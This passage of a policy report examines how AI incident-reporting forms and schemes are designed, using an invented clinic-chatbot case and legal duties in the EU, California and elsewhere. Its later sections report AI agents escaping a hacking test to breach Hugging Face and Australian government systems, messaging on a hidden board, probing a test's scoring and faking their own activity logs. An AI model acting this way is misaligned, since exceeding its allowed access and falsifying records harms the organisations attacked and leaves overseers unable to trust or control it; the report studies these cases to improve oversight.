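If the scheme used separate forms, as the NHS does, a conscientious nurse might fill in both, and 31 stopped messages would be counted as 62 events. It is safer to store each case once and derive its labels from two fields. One field records whether harm followed. The other records who or what prevented or limited the harm, with the answers "a person", "a safeguard", "the AI system", "luck" and "not known". Any of the first three makes the case a positive event, whether or not harm followed. The cases of the 403 patients who received the advice and didn't act on it would start as "not known", since some may have ignored the message and others may have asked a pharmacist.

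### When a rise could be good or bad

Some safeguards produce counts that are hard to interpret, whether they are high or low. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the operator's protocol must include a notification referring the user to a crisis service such as a suicide hotline. From 1 July 2027, each operator must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many of these notifications it issued in the previous calendar year, and the office will post the data online.

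A rise in referrals could mean more distress or better detection, even though each referral looks like a positive event because a safeguard acted to limit harm. The figures below are invented and leave out false alarms.

| | Year 1 | Year 2, if distress rose | Year 2, if detection improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with suicidal thoughts | 4,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Share detected | 50% | 50% | 75% |
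| Referrals published | 2,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Conversations missed | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |

Published referrals could rise from 2,000 to 3,000 whether the number of people the chatbot failed to refer grew by half or fell by half. Referrals could also rise because the service gained users, a more sensitive detector raised more false alarms, or one person received ten notifications during a bad week.

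The law doesn't let operators explain any of this in the report. They must also describe their protocols for dealing with suicidal thoughts, but the report may include "only the information listed", so an operator can't add its number of users or the date it changed its detector. The same clause sensibly bans personal information, but a total number of conversations would identify nobody, and the legislature could have asked for one.

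An earlier version of the bill, summarised in a California Legislature analysis, would have required regular independent audits and two counts, one of how often the operator detected suicidal thoughts and one of how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. The second count would have been easier to interpret, since few readers would mistake a high figure for a success.

A later law appears to have left the referral count in place. Governor Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026, and according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026), it replaced the 2025 law's duties towards known minors with a longer set of child safety rules. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) lists an amendment to the section on referrals but none to the section on the yearly count.

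For any number of this kind, an AI scheme should ask for the exposure, the date of each change to the detector, and an estimate of what the detector missed. Trained staff could produce the estimate by reading a random sample of conversations, including ones that triggered no referral. In the invented example, the estimate would show whether the operator was missing 3,000 conversations or 1,000.

### Self-praise, padding and net scores

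Developers that have to disclose their failures will want to list many prevented harms beside them. Software makes that list easy to pad, because a filter that blocks 10,000 mildly rude messages a day could log each one as a positive event.

Requiring a written account removes much of this exaggeration. A reporter who has to name the harm and the act that prevented it will struggle to make a rude message look serious. Nobody can write 10,000 accounts, so for automatic blocks the scheme should ask for one account per fault and take the count from the log. It should also check some accounts against transcripts, because a company can invent a prevented harm more easily than an injury.

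The added workload is a reasonable concern. *The Rise of Patient Safety-II*, a commentary on hospital reporting, argues that health services collect too much data and do too little with it, and that staff who see no result lose interest in reporting. If a scheme's staff can't read all the positive accounts, it would do better to collect counts of these events and ask for written accounts of only a sample.

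The worst use of positive events would be to subtract the bad events from them. The clinic chatbot, with 31 catches and 2 people harmed, would score 29. Another invented chatbot, which gives wrong advice to ten patients but harms nobody because a nurse stops all ten messages, would score 10. The chatbot that put two people in hospital would score nearly three times higher, and its developer could raise the score further by releasing a worse model behind the same filter. A ratio of good events to bad ones has the same fault. There is also no reason to treat a rescue and an injury as equal and opposite, since even customers of an ordinary professional service gave bad incidents more weight than good ones.

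The scheme should keep the totals separate and never publish a net score. Because a company can still put its 31 catches in a press release, the scheme should publish that figure in the same line as the 443 messages generated and the two people harmed.

Positive reports may also reveal faults that a scheme would otherwise miss. A clinic group that hesitates to report a failure may be willing to report that its nurse caught one. Because the chatbot still gave the wrong advice, the scheme's staff should open a fault record straight away and ask the other two clinic groups whether their patients received the same message.

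## Dividing the form between fixed fields and free text

After choosing which events to record, the designer decides which questions should be fixed fields and which to leave to the free-text account.

### Four tests for a field

A question should be a field only if it passes all four of these tests:

- The designer can write down the possible answers, or their format, before any reports arrive. "Did the patient need hospital treatment?" qualifies, and so does a date or a number of people. "What did the chatbot get wrong?" doesn't, because the next fault may be one that nobody has imagined.
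- Somebody will total the answers. The designer should be able to name the published table or the staff decision that will use the total.
- The reporter can know the answer. A nurse knows whether a patient phoned the clinic, but not what data the developer used to train the model.
- The list of answers doesn't suggest a cause. If a form offers "user misunderstood the answer" as an option, some reporters will tick it who would never have written it.

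Everything else belongs in the account.

Fixed fields are necessary because an omission from a written account means very little. If a patient doesn't mention a nurse, perhaps no nurse read the message, or perhaps one did and the patient never found out, so staff reading the account later couldn't safely record "no". A field with the answers "yes", "no" and "don't know" removes most of that doubt.

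Severity grade is a poor fixed field. Choosing between "incident" and "serious incident" requires interpreting a legal definition, and a worried nurse and a company lawyer will interpret it differently. It is better to ask what the reporter saw, such as whether anyone died, stayed in hospital or saw a doctor, and let the scheme's staff work out the grade.

The tests for fixed fields are strict, and researchers will sooner or later want a total that no field supplies. Staff can often recover it by coding the written accounts, though less reliably. That is usually better than adding fields in case somebody wants them, because each extra question takes every reporter more time, and tired people tick whatever gets them to the next page.

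### The two reports that American banks file

US financial regulators have long used both a rigid form and a mixed one. Frase and Dixon describe how the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 led to the Currency Transaction Report, which banks must file for any transaction of more than $10,000. The report is highly structured and easy to analyse, but criminals knew the threshold and found ways to move money without triggering a report. Somebody with $18,000 in cash might, for example, deposit $9,000 on each of two days.

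A later amendment added the Suspicious Activity Report. It has many categories, free-text fields and room for pages of background. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network updates the categories as new trends emerge. Banks must file the report under some conditions, but can also file one on any activity they consider suspicious. Frase and Dixon judge it messier and harder to analyse than the older report, but much better at catching new kinds of crime.

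The banking precedent gives only limited support for free text, because the newer report added written accounts and also let banks report a transaction of any size. If banks had filed it only for transactions above $10,000, the two deposits of $9,000 would still have gone unreported, however good the written accounts were. An AI scheme that accepted only events involving more than 100 users would likewise miss smaller ones, whatever its form looked like. A bank is also describing its customer's conduct, while an AI developer is describing its own and has more reason to leave things out.

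The updatable categories are easier to copy. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a list of AI technologies drawn up before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". But every change to a list makes this year's totals harder to compare with last year's. Staff should add a new option with a start date and never change the meaning of an existing one. They should then reread the old accounts filed under "other" to see which incidents the new option would have covered, which they could not do from counts alone.

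Banks still file both reports, and an AI scheme can similarly keep a few fields unchanged for years while revising the rest.

### Where existing AI forms draw the line

Five published designs for AI incident reports divide the form differently between fixed fields and free text. Perset and colleagues set out the OECD's 29 criteria. The European Commission has drafted a template for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), and has a separate one for general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models on the EU market. The second template's fields follow the EU's Code of Practice for such models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the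 EU AI Act*, a lawyers' commentary, covers the same template, whose first items are the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events and the model involved.

Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, propose nine components for a compulsory regime. They wrote the paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The July 2026 template by Sidhu and colleagues is the newest of the five.

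| Design | Account of the event | Question about the cause | Uncertain answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perset and colleagues (OECD) | One compulsory open description | Compulsory list, with room for text | Reporters can skip 22 of the 29 criteria |
| European Commission, high-risk draft | One box for what went wrong, the effects and the likely cause | In the same box, then again in the final report | "Estimated" number of users |
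| European Commission, general-purpose models | Harm, victims and chain of events | Within the chain of events | Best approximations of dates |
| Dixon and Frase (CSET) | Regulators choose the format | Technical factors and other factors, recorded separately | Some answers can wait for an investigation |
| Sidhu and colleagues | What the system did, without causes | A separate compulsory section, with text and tick-boxes | "Known", "estimated" or "unknown" |

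The designs differ most on causes. The OECD's compulsory list includes a field for how the AI system relates to the incident, with options such as direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act and human error. A single option covers "overreliance and intentional misuse", so a patient who believed the chatbot and a person who abused it could be counted together. In the clinic example, a nurse would probably tick "direct cause", and the software company might tick "overreliance". Neither would know the cause yet, so the total would mostly reflect who had filed the reports.

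The Commission's high-risk draft has no such list, but it mixes observation with inference by requiring reporters to describe what went wrong with the system, the effects and the "likely causality" in a single box. The Commission has a legal reason to ask about causality, because a provider's duty to report depends on a causal link between the system and the harm, or the reasonable likelihood of one. Still, a reader can't easily tell which sentences the provider has checked and which are guesses.

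Sidhu and colleagues handle this better. They ask reporters to describe what the system did or failed to do, with the instruction "Avoid causal explanations", and ask about suspected causes much later, after the section on impact. Oddly, they mark the question on causes as compulsory but not the description, which may be an oversight.

They also have a reasonable argument for listing causes. They warn that open questions with too little guidance may produce uninformative reports, and that a reporter who sees only "likely causality" may not know what to write. Their template therefore names the factors to consider, including data, the model, user behaviour and gaps in policy, and has an "Unknown" box. This suits a developer's engineers, who can check each factor. A nurse can't check any of them except perhaps user behaviour, so a list would push her towards blaming the patient. It would be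 safer to replace the list on the clinic staff's form with one optional line for anything they suspect. The developer can complete the list in a later report, once it has evidence for the answers.

Several of the OECD's criteria, such as whether the incident involved several AI systems interacting, are single checkboxes with a short explanation if ticked. An empty checkbox could mean "no", "I don't know" or "I didn't read this far". Sidhu and colleagues' three labels avoid this ambiguity with one extra click. Their template applies the labels to dates, economic damage and the numbers of users and non-users affected.

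Some of the existing questions fail the tests because few reporters could answer them. The Commission's high-risk draft has spaces for a serial number, a lot or batch number and a firmware version, which make sense for a machine but not for a chatbot. The format of its "date and time" of detection field has no place for the time. Dixon and Frase want the developer's technical documentation and an ethical impact assessment. Under the OECD's optional criteria, reporters choose which of 14 principles, such as robustness, accountability and human autonomy, the incident affects. A patient could not do that consistently. If reporters give the system's name and their clinic, the scheme's staff can find the documentation and assign the principles themselves.

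The OECD's 29 criteria include such questions partly because of how the team chose them. It collected 88 criteria from four resources, one of them a portal for product recalls. It kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the four and added 19 to fill gaps. This is a sensible way to make databases compatible, but it doesn't test whether reporters know the answers. Perset and colleagues say the framework defines the format of the data rather than the form people see, so a scheme can adopt the criteria and have its own staff fill in half of them.

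### Asking for a useful account

A box labelled "Describe the incident" will often get "Chatbot gave wrong information". Four prompts cover most of what an investigator needs:

1. What was happening beforehand? What was the person trying to do, and what did they type or ask?
2. What did the AI system do? Copy its words exactly if you can, or attach the transcript.
3. What did people do next, including anyone who noticed a problem or stepped in?
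4. What happened as a result, as far as you know?

None of the prompts contains "error", "failure" or "went wrong", so a nurse can use them for a rescue as easily as for an injury. They also follow the order of events, which is how most people tell a story. An optional fifth prompt could ask what was absent but would have helped, as counselling researchers have done.

The account should go in one large box with the prompts visible beside it. When each prompt has its own box, people tend to repeat themselves from box to box or put the whole story in the first, though separate boxes would make it easier to see which prompts the reporter had ignored. The form shouldn't set a minimum length, because a nurse who has said everything in 40 words will pad the account to reach 100.

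Whether fields or text should come first is harder to decide. Fields are quick to fill in, so if they come first, a reporter who gives up halfway will still have left some countable answers. The scheme can also act on a reported death before she has finished typing. This is probably why the Commission's high-risk draft puts its eight classes of serious incident in the opening section, long before the description. But a reporter who has just ticked "harm to a person's health" is likely to write an account that justifies the tick and leaves out whatever doesn't fit.

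A compromise is to ask first for a few neutral facts (the reporter's role, the system and the date), then for the written account, then for harm and numbers, and last for suspected causes. Sidhu and colleagues' template roughly follows this order. A scheme with enough reports could test the choice by randomly assigning half its reporters to each version for a few months, then comparing how many people finished and how often the accounts contained a fact that the fields did not.

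One extra field is worth adding straight after the account: "Did you see this yourself, read it in a log or transcript, or hear it from someone else?" Flanagan wanted first-hand observers, and a scheme that accepts second-hand reports should at least identify them.

### Initial, follow-up and final reports

On the first day, the clinic knows that one patient is in hospital. Searching the logs will take days, and the software company may need weeks to find the cause. If the form requires all this information at once, reports will be late or contain invented answers.

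Frase and Dixon suggest that a death might require a fast first report with basic details, followed by an analysis of causes. European law already works this way for some digital products. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning of a severe security incident within 24 hours, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). A fuller notification is due within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. AI developers have the same staged design with their own deadlines.

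The Commission's high-risk draft shows how the stages can work on paper. The provider marks each report as initial, follow-up, final or a combined initial and final, and gives the expected date of the next one. An initial report contains preliminary findings, first corrective steps and plans for further investigation, while the final report gives the provider's conclusion on root causes. A provider can close the case as "non-reportable", but has to explain why. Scheme staff should read those explanations closely, because this is the easiest way an awkward case could drop out of the total.

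Each stage needs the same reference number, because otherwise three reports about one fault could be mistaken for three. Sidhu and colleagues propose that the receiving body assign the number to the initial report and time-stamp every submission automatically.

Later reports should never overwrite earlier ones. A nurse's hurried account on the first day may contain a detail that a lawyer removes from the final version, and a count that changes from "unknown" to "142" shows how long a clinic took to find out the number.

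### The clinic's form, filled in

The table shows how staff at one of the three invented clinic groups might complete a short form. This group's chatbot produced 150 of the 443 wrong messages. A practice nurse files the first report the morning after a patient collapses, and the practice manager files the second two weeks later.

| Field | Initial report, 3 March | Follow-up report, 17 March |
|---|---|---|
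| Reporter's role | Clinic staff | Clinic staff |
| How the reporter knows | Read a transcript; heard from someone else | Searched the logs; heard from patients |
| AI system and version | Patient chatbot, version unknown | Patient chatbot, version 4.2 |
| First wrong answer | 2 March, estimated | 26 February, known |
| Chatbot stopped giving the answer | Unknown | 4 March, known |
| Last time a patient followed it | 2 March, estimated | 6 March, known |
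| Messages with the wrong answer | Unknown | 150, known |
| Stopped before reaching a patient | Unknown | 8, known (filter 5, nurses 3) |
| Patients who received it | Unknown | 142, known |
| Patients who followed it | 1, estimated | 3, known |
| Patients who needed hospital treatment | 1, known | 1, known |
| Who or what prevented or limited harm | A person | A person; a safeguard |

The nurse's account, also invented, might read:

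> A patient's daughter rang at 8.40 this morning. Her mother is 71 and takes one blood pressure tablet a day. She forgot Sunday's, and on Monday afternoon she asked the chatbot on our website what to do. I've read the transcript and attached it. The chatbot told her to take two tablets together to catch up. Our leaflet says to leave out the missed one. She took two at about six. Her daughter found her on the kitchen floor at nine and called an ambulance, and the hospital is keeping her in until tomorrow. I've told the practice manager, who is asking the software company if we can switch off questions about medicines. I don't know if anyone else got the same answer.

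This took the nurse a few minutes, and it gives the software company enough to start investigating. The company can search its logs for questions about missed doses. The nurse compared the answer with the clinic's leaflet, so a reader can see why she thought it was wrong. She didn't guess at a cause, and she couldn't have known about the update on 26 February.

The manager's follow-up account would be shorter and would explain that staff phoned all 142 patients, and that one had written the advice on a card and followed it on 6 March, two days after the company withdrew the update. The fields alone would show the gap between 4 and 6 March but not that the patient had kept the advice on a card.

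### Letting a language model help

A nurse with a full waiting room might ask a language model to write her report. This help would be especially useful to a patient writing in a second language or someone who finds forms difficult, and some reports would not be written without it.

The main danger is that a model can turn a few notes into a fluent account containing things the reporter never saw. From "patient took double dose, fainted", it might add that she felt dizzy first, because people often do. It might also add a likely cause, which the description is meant to leave out. Sidhu and colleagues mention research that uses language models to infer candidate causes from incident reports. If a model had also drafted the reports, the research would partly be analysing the drafting model's guesses. Drafts by the same model will also resemble one another, and staff looking for a common fault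 could mistake a shared phrase for evidence of one.

A better use is to let the model ask questions after the reporter has written something. If the nurse's account lacked the chatbot's exact words, the model could ask her to paste them. This is close to what a human interviewer did in Flanagan's method. The questions need limits, though, because one like "Did the patient ignore the warning?" suggests a cause just as a tick-box would. The scheme should store the reporter's original text beside any edited or translated version, and record that a model helped.

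Ordinary software can fill in the version number, the times and the message count from the logs, usually more accurately than a person would type them. A language model could also read the account and suggest whether anybody was harmed, but a busy reporter will tend to accept whatever is already on the screen. The form should therefore pre-fill the log data and leave the questions about people blank. Only the reporter should be able to mark an answer "known".

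A developer shouldn't supply the software that drafts a patient's complaint about that developer's chatbot, even if the drafts are fair. Also, accounts of medical events contain private details, so the patient or nurse needs to know where the text goes before typing it.

### Signs of a failing form

Some trouble shows up in the reports themselves, and staff can check for it every few months.

| Sign | Likely reason | Repair |
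|---|---|---|
| Many answers of "other" | The list lacks a common kind of event | Read those accounts and add an option if many describe the same thing |
| Many answers of "unknown", even in final reports | The reporter can't know the answer | Ask someone else, or drop the question |
| Nearly everyone gives the same answer | The question separates nothing | Drop it |
| Empty or very short accounts | The prompts are vague, or the form is too long | Shorten the form before rewriting the prompts |
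| The same text in reports of different events | Reporters are pasting a template, or a model is drafting | Ask for a transcript, and phone some of the reporters |
| Fields that contradict the account | The wording is unclear, or the reporter is minimising the harm | Compare a random sample of reports by hand |

There is no correct share of reports for the "other" category. If 40 of 200 reports fall under it and 25 of the 40 describe chatbots giving advice on missed doses, the list needs a new option. If the 40 have nothing in common, the staff should leave the category as it is. A share of zero may mean that reporters are forcing odd events into the nearest option.

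Staff should check copied text before treating it as careless. Three clinic groups reporting the same faulty update may all paste in the software company's customer notice, which helps staff link the records. The same paragraph attached to three unrelated events is more likely to be careless.

Contradictions between the fixed fields and the written account are the most useful sign and the slowest to find. A report might answer "no" to "Did anyone need hospital treatment?" but mention an ambulance in the account. If this happens with many reporters, the question is probably unclear, and people may think "treatment" excludes a night under observation. If it happens mainly with one company, staff should call that company. In both cases, staff should correct the total, keep the original answer and note who changed it, because a deliberately wrong answer is also evidence.

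## When developers report

In the invented clinic example, the software company can fill in fields that no clinic can. Its release records show which version went out on 26 February. It can find all 443 wrong messages with one search of its logs, whereas each clinic group can search only its own. The company also knows how many conversations the chatbot held while the fault lasted, which is the exposure figure needed to calculate any rate. It doesn't know that nine patients followed the advice, or that two went to hospital, unless the clinics tell it.

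Developers are also the main observers of what their models do before release. A company may run thousands of copies of a model in tests, or use it to write its own software, where customers don't see what it does. These copies are often agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, using websites and running programs, without a person approving each step.

Much of what a developer knows comes from monitors, which are programs that scan conversations and logs for signs of trouble. They produce counts that nobody could compile by hand, but they miss a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Yan and colleagues of incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people raised 38.3 per cent of the incidents and monitors raised the rest. The share that monitors miss is probably higher, because the analysis could only include incidents that people or monitors had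 found. For example, if people raised 383 of 1,000 recorded incidents and another 200 went unnoticed, the monitors caught 617 of 1,200, or about 51 per cent.

Incidents in a cloud service differ from harm to people, so the figure may not apply to a chatbot. If anything, monitors should do worse there, since an unresponsive server is easier to detect than a fluent wrong answer about tablets. A developer's report should state whether a monitor or a person first raised the event, and a scheme shouldn't count "our monitors found nothing" as zero incidents.

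### What developers have reason to withhold

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, note in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that developers are reluctant to disclose information that may increase their legal exposure. Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold information, which vary with the kind of information.

| Information | Why a developer might hold it back | How a scheme can check |
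|---|---|---|
| Logs | They could become evidence in a lawsuit, and they contain customers' private messages | Require the developer to keep them, and read a sample |
| Dates of model changes | They show which decision came just before the fault | Ask deployers when the answers changed |
| Exposure | Competitors would like to know how much people use the product | Take the exact figure in confidence and publish a range |
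| Automated counts | A small change to a monitor's settings can lower the total | Ask for the rule behind the count and the date of every change |
| Events in internal testing | Outsiders may never find out | Use auditors, and give employees their own channel |

Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a secure inbox run by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models. Engineers, contractors and compliance staff can report without giving their names and still answer follow-up questions, which most anonymous forms don't allow. California's legislators, by contrast, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections in SB 53, according to a State Assembly analysis of the bill.

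Developers sometimes fail to report an incident because they don't know about it. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in November that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

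### Duties and deadlines

The table gives the legal position on 4 December 2026.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | Since August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | The main high-risk obligations begin in December 2027 or August 2028 |
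| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | From January 2027 |

Under the first EU duty, which covers the models themselves, providers must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, along with possible corrective measures. They can show compliance by following the Code of Practice. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) describes the Code as a voluntary instrument that fills the gap until harmonised standards exist. Reporting deadlines depend on the severity of the incident (Christoph, 2026, *The EU's Real AI Leverage*). A provider that breaks the rules risks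 a fine of €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Signatories to the Code recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", as Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. He also notes that the Code lists near misses, which the AI Act never mentions, as a reason to reassess a model's risks. Developers therefore have to take account of near misses but don't have to report them to anyone.

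The duty for high-risk systems has little practical effect yet, because the EU's 2026 "Omnibus" amendments postponed the rules for those systems until the dates in the table.

No US federal law clearly requires developers to report when agents break out of a test, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), so the duties come from the states. In June 2025, experts convened at Governor Newsom's request recommended a system for reporting adverse events. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), argued that such a system would let the state follow the effects of AI after release, and that its thresholds should be easy to change. California enacted SB 53 that autumn, and the law took effect at the start of 2026, as Forkast notes.

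Under SB 53, developers report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which must also give members of the public a way to report. The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. The amendments that reduced it from $10 million in an earlier draft also limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. The statute, as published by CounselStack, requires the office to send a report on the subject to the Legislature and the Governor. Large developers must also send the office a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to the office's page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

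New York and Illinois will shorten the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, with essentially the same definition of an incident. The change will speed up reports that developers already have to file, but it won't require them to report events outside the definition. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met that definition.

### The breach of Hugging Face as a reporting case

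In the July breach, OpenAI's agents used a software flaw to escape an internal hacking test and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The July dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and Fortune's coverage.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity by its agents |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion and stops it |
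| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the attack to its own testing, and says so publicly before the end of the month |
| 10 August | A California official tells legislators that the breach fell below the reporting threshold |
| 26 August | METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes its investigation |
| 6 November | The European Commission asks OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there have been |

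Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, the San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported. If Hugging Face had missed it, the public record would have depended on OpenAI finding the trail in its logs and choosing to publish what it found.

California's SB 53 played no part. At the hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He spoke before METR published its finding that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Faked logs seem much closer to the law's clause on models that deceive their developer, although OpenAI's lawyers would have had many grounds to dispute whether the clause's conditions were met. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was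 unclear whether anyone was complying with the law at all.

OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, as Henning reported in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, an article for the news site Euractiv. Whether the company had to is disputed. Fischer and Presta doubt that the breach fits the Act's definition of a serious incident, since it caused no death, disrupted no critical infrastructure and did no serious damage to property. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it isn't binding. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be.

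Some lawyers also argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, and Bertuzzi (2026) raised the same doubt in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*. A Commission official answered that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Under this reading, a developer can't know it has a duty until a model has escaped, so it has little reason to prepare the logs and contacts it will need.

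Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient. The office already had the power to demand more and had sent developers its first binding requests for information on 29 August, on safety and on copyright, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on 4 December, cites unnamed sources who expect formal proceedings that month or in January. Officially, the Commission has only sent requests for information.

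### What the outside investigators added

OpenAI allowed two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the incident. They found that the agents had been leaving one another messages on a hidden board. About 1,200 agents found the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Mission Local describes the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test, but METR concluded that the agents were mostly trying to work out how the test's scoring program worked. Better protection for the answers would help if Mission Local is right, but if METR is right, the developer would have to look at what its training rewards.

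OpenAI set the conditions for the investigation. The investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. As a result, their account describes the agents in detail but includes almost nothing about the company.

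The faked logs are a problem for any scheme that uses a developer's logs to check everyone else's accounts. An agent that can write to its own log can change the evidence, so the developer has to store a second copy where the agents cannot reach it.

### Counting the breach, and the others that summer

Under the rule of one record per fault, the breach gets one main record and one linked record for Hugging Face. The number of agents, 700, goes in a field, as the 443 messages do in the clinic example. Agents are a poor unit to count because they are copies. If OpenAI had started twice as many, perhaps 1,400 would have joined in, but the flaw and the affected company would have been the same. Hugging Face detected the breach itself, which also makes it a positive event, and that belongs in the same record.

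Defining a fault as whatever a single correction would have removed has a weakness here, because either of two corrections would have prevented the breach. Fixing the software flaw would have kept the agents off the internet, and a model that stayed within the limits of its task would not have used the flaw. The count is one whichever cause the developer names, but a company will naturally prefer "software flaw", which sounds like an ordinary bug. The record should name both the flaw and the model's behavior.

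The number of faults that summer is harder to establish. Henning lists two more events involving OpenAI's agents. In one, they used a German-language website as an improvised message board. In the other, independent researchers said that agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a security weakness. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it couldn't confirm the rest. It filed no formal report with the EU on either event. Agents also got into Australian government systems in June.

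The scheme's staff would open four provisional records and merge any that turned out to have the same cause, which only OpenAI's logs can show. Virkkunen described roughly this difficulty in November, when she said that the Commission had received incident reports but had no overall picture. Her office asked how many incidents had occurred and which of them were in Europe, but unless it also specified what counted as one incident, OpenAI could truthfully answer one, four or 700.

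### The Services Australia case

Hugging Face could see that somebody had broken in, but the Australian government apparently could not and had to wait for OpenAI to tell it. In June an OpenAI agent gained access to data from Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health scheme, and to three other systems. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government in mid-September, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays a report in The Guardian. Fischer and Presta add that the notice went by email to a general public inbox.

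Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the effect on privacy as minor and said the agent did not seem to have obtained citizens' personal data. The delay in reporting caused more trouble than the breach, and OpenAI later apologised, saying it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its own investigation.

Staged reports address this problem because the first report needs to include only what the company already knows. The deadline has to run from the day someone at the company first has good reason to suspect an incident, because a company could postpone a deadline that ran from the end of its internal investigation. An official contact that sends back a reference number would also have helped, since nobody can prove when a message sent to a busy public inbox was read.

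A deadline alone would not have been enough. California's 15-day reporting deadline, counted from mid-August, would have passed before September, but the access probably would not have counted as an incident there because it physically harmed nobody.

The government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review. It will consider compulsory notification within set times and six obligations for AI companies, including safety controls throughout development and independent assessment of models. It also plans a new AI safety regulator. The review also recommended considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm, which could apply to a developer that took no reasonable steps to stop a model from acting harmfully.

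Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test that an outside laboratory was running, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. When a developer hires someone else to run its tests, each holds part of the evidence. A scheme should require both to report, since each may otherwise assume that the other has filed, and should link the two reports by reference number.

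### Near misses and internal use

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, responded to the summer's events with *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published on 18 September 2026. The paper recommends seven changes to the state and EU rules. Two of them would widen what developers must report, one by adding near misses and the other by adding incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

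The Hugging Face breach is a good argument for the second change, because the agents were not in any released product. The main objection is that failures ought to happen in testing. A company that has to report every bad result may run gentler tests, and regulators would then know less. Hacking tests also produce thousands of failed attempts, so a rule that covered each one would overwhelm the people reading the reports.

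A scheme can meet both objections by requiring the developer to file a full report whenever an agent reaches any system outside the test environment set up for it, even if the agent does no damage. For failures inside that environment, the developer files a quarterly count and a written account of the most serious few. The EU's research exemption need not prevent this, since the AI Office could ask for the quarterly figures under the Code without extending the Act.

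OpenAI has asked California to move partway toward this approach. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, in The Next Web, reports that the company's proposed definition of a serious incident covers behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The word "could" would bring in some near misses. The breach of Hugging Face would presumably qualify, but agents chatting on somebody else's website would not, because no confidential information was involved. The Australian case would depend on whether the data behind a statistics portal was confidential. A company would have to decide that about its own incident in the first few days, when it has a strong interest in the answer. A test based on whether an agent left its environment is easier to apply.

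### Preserved logs and traceable agents

GovAI also wants the rules to specify what data developers must preserve. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish technical records, which show how people used the system, what an agent did and how its permissions changed, from organisational records, which show design decisions, the safeguards in place and who approved what. Investigators of the Hugging Face breach would have needed organisational records to learn why the irregular activity in May did not lead to a halt.

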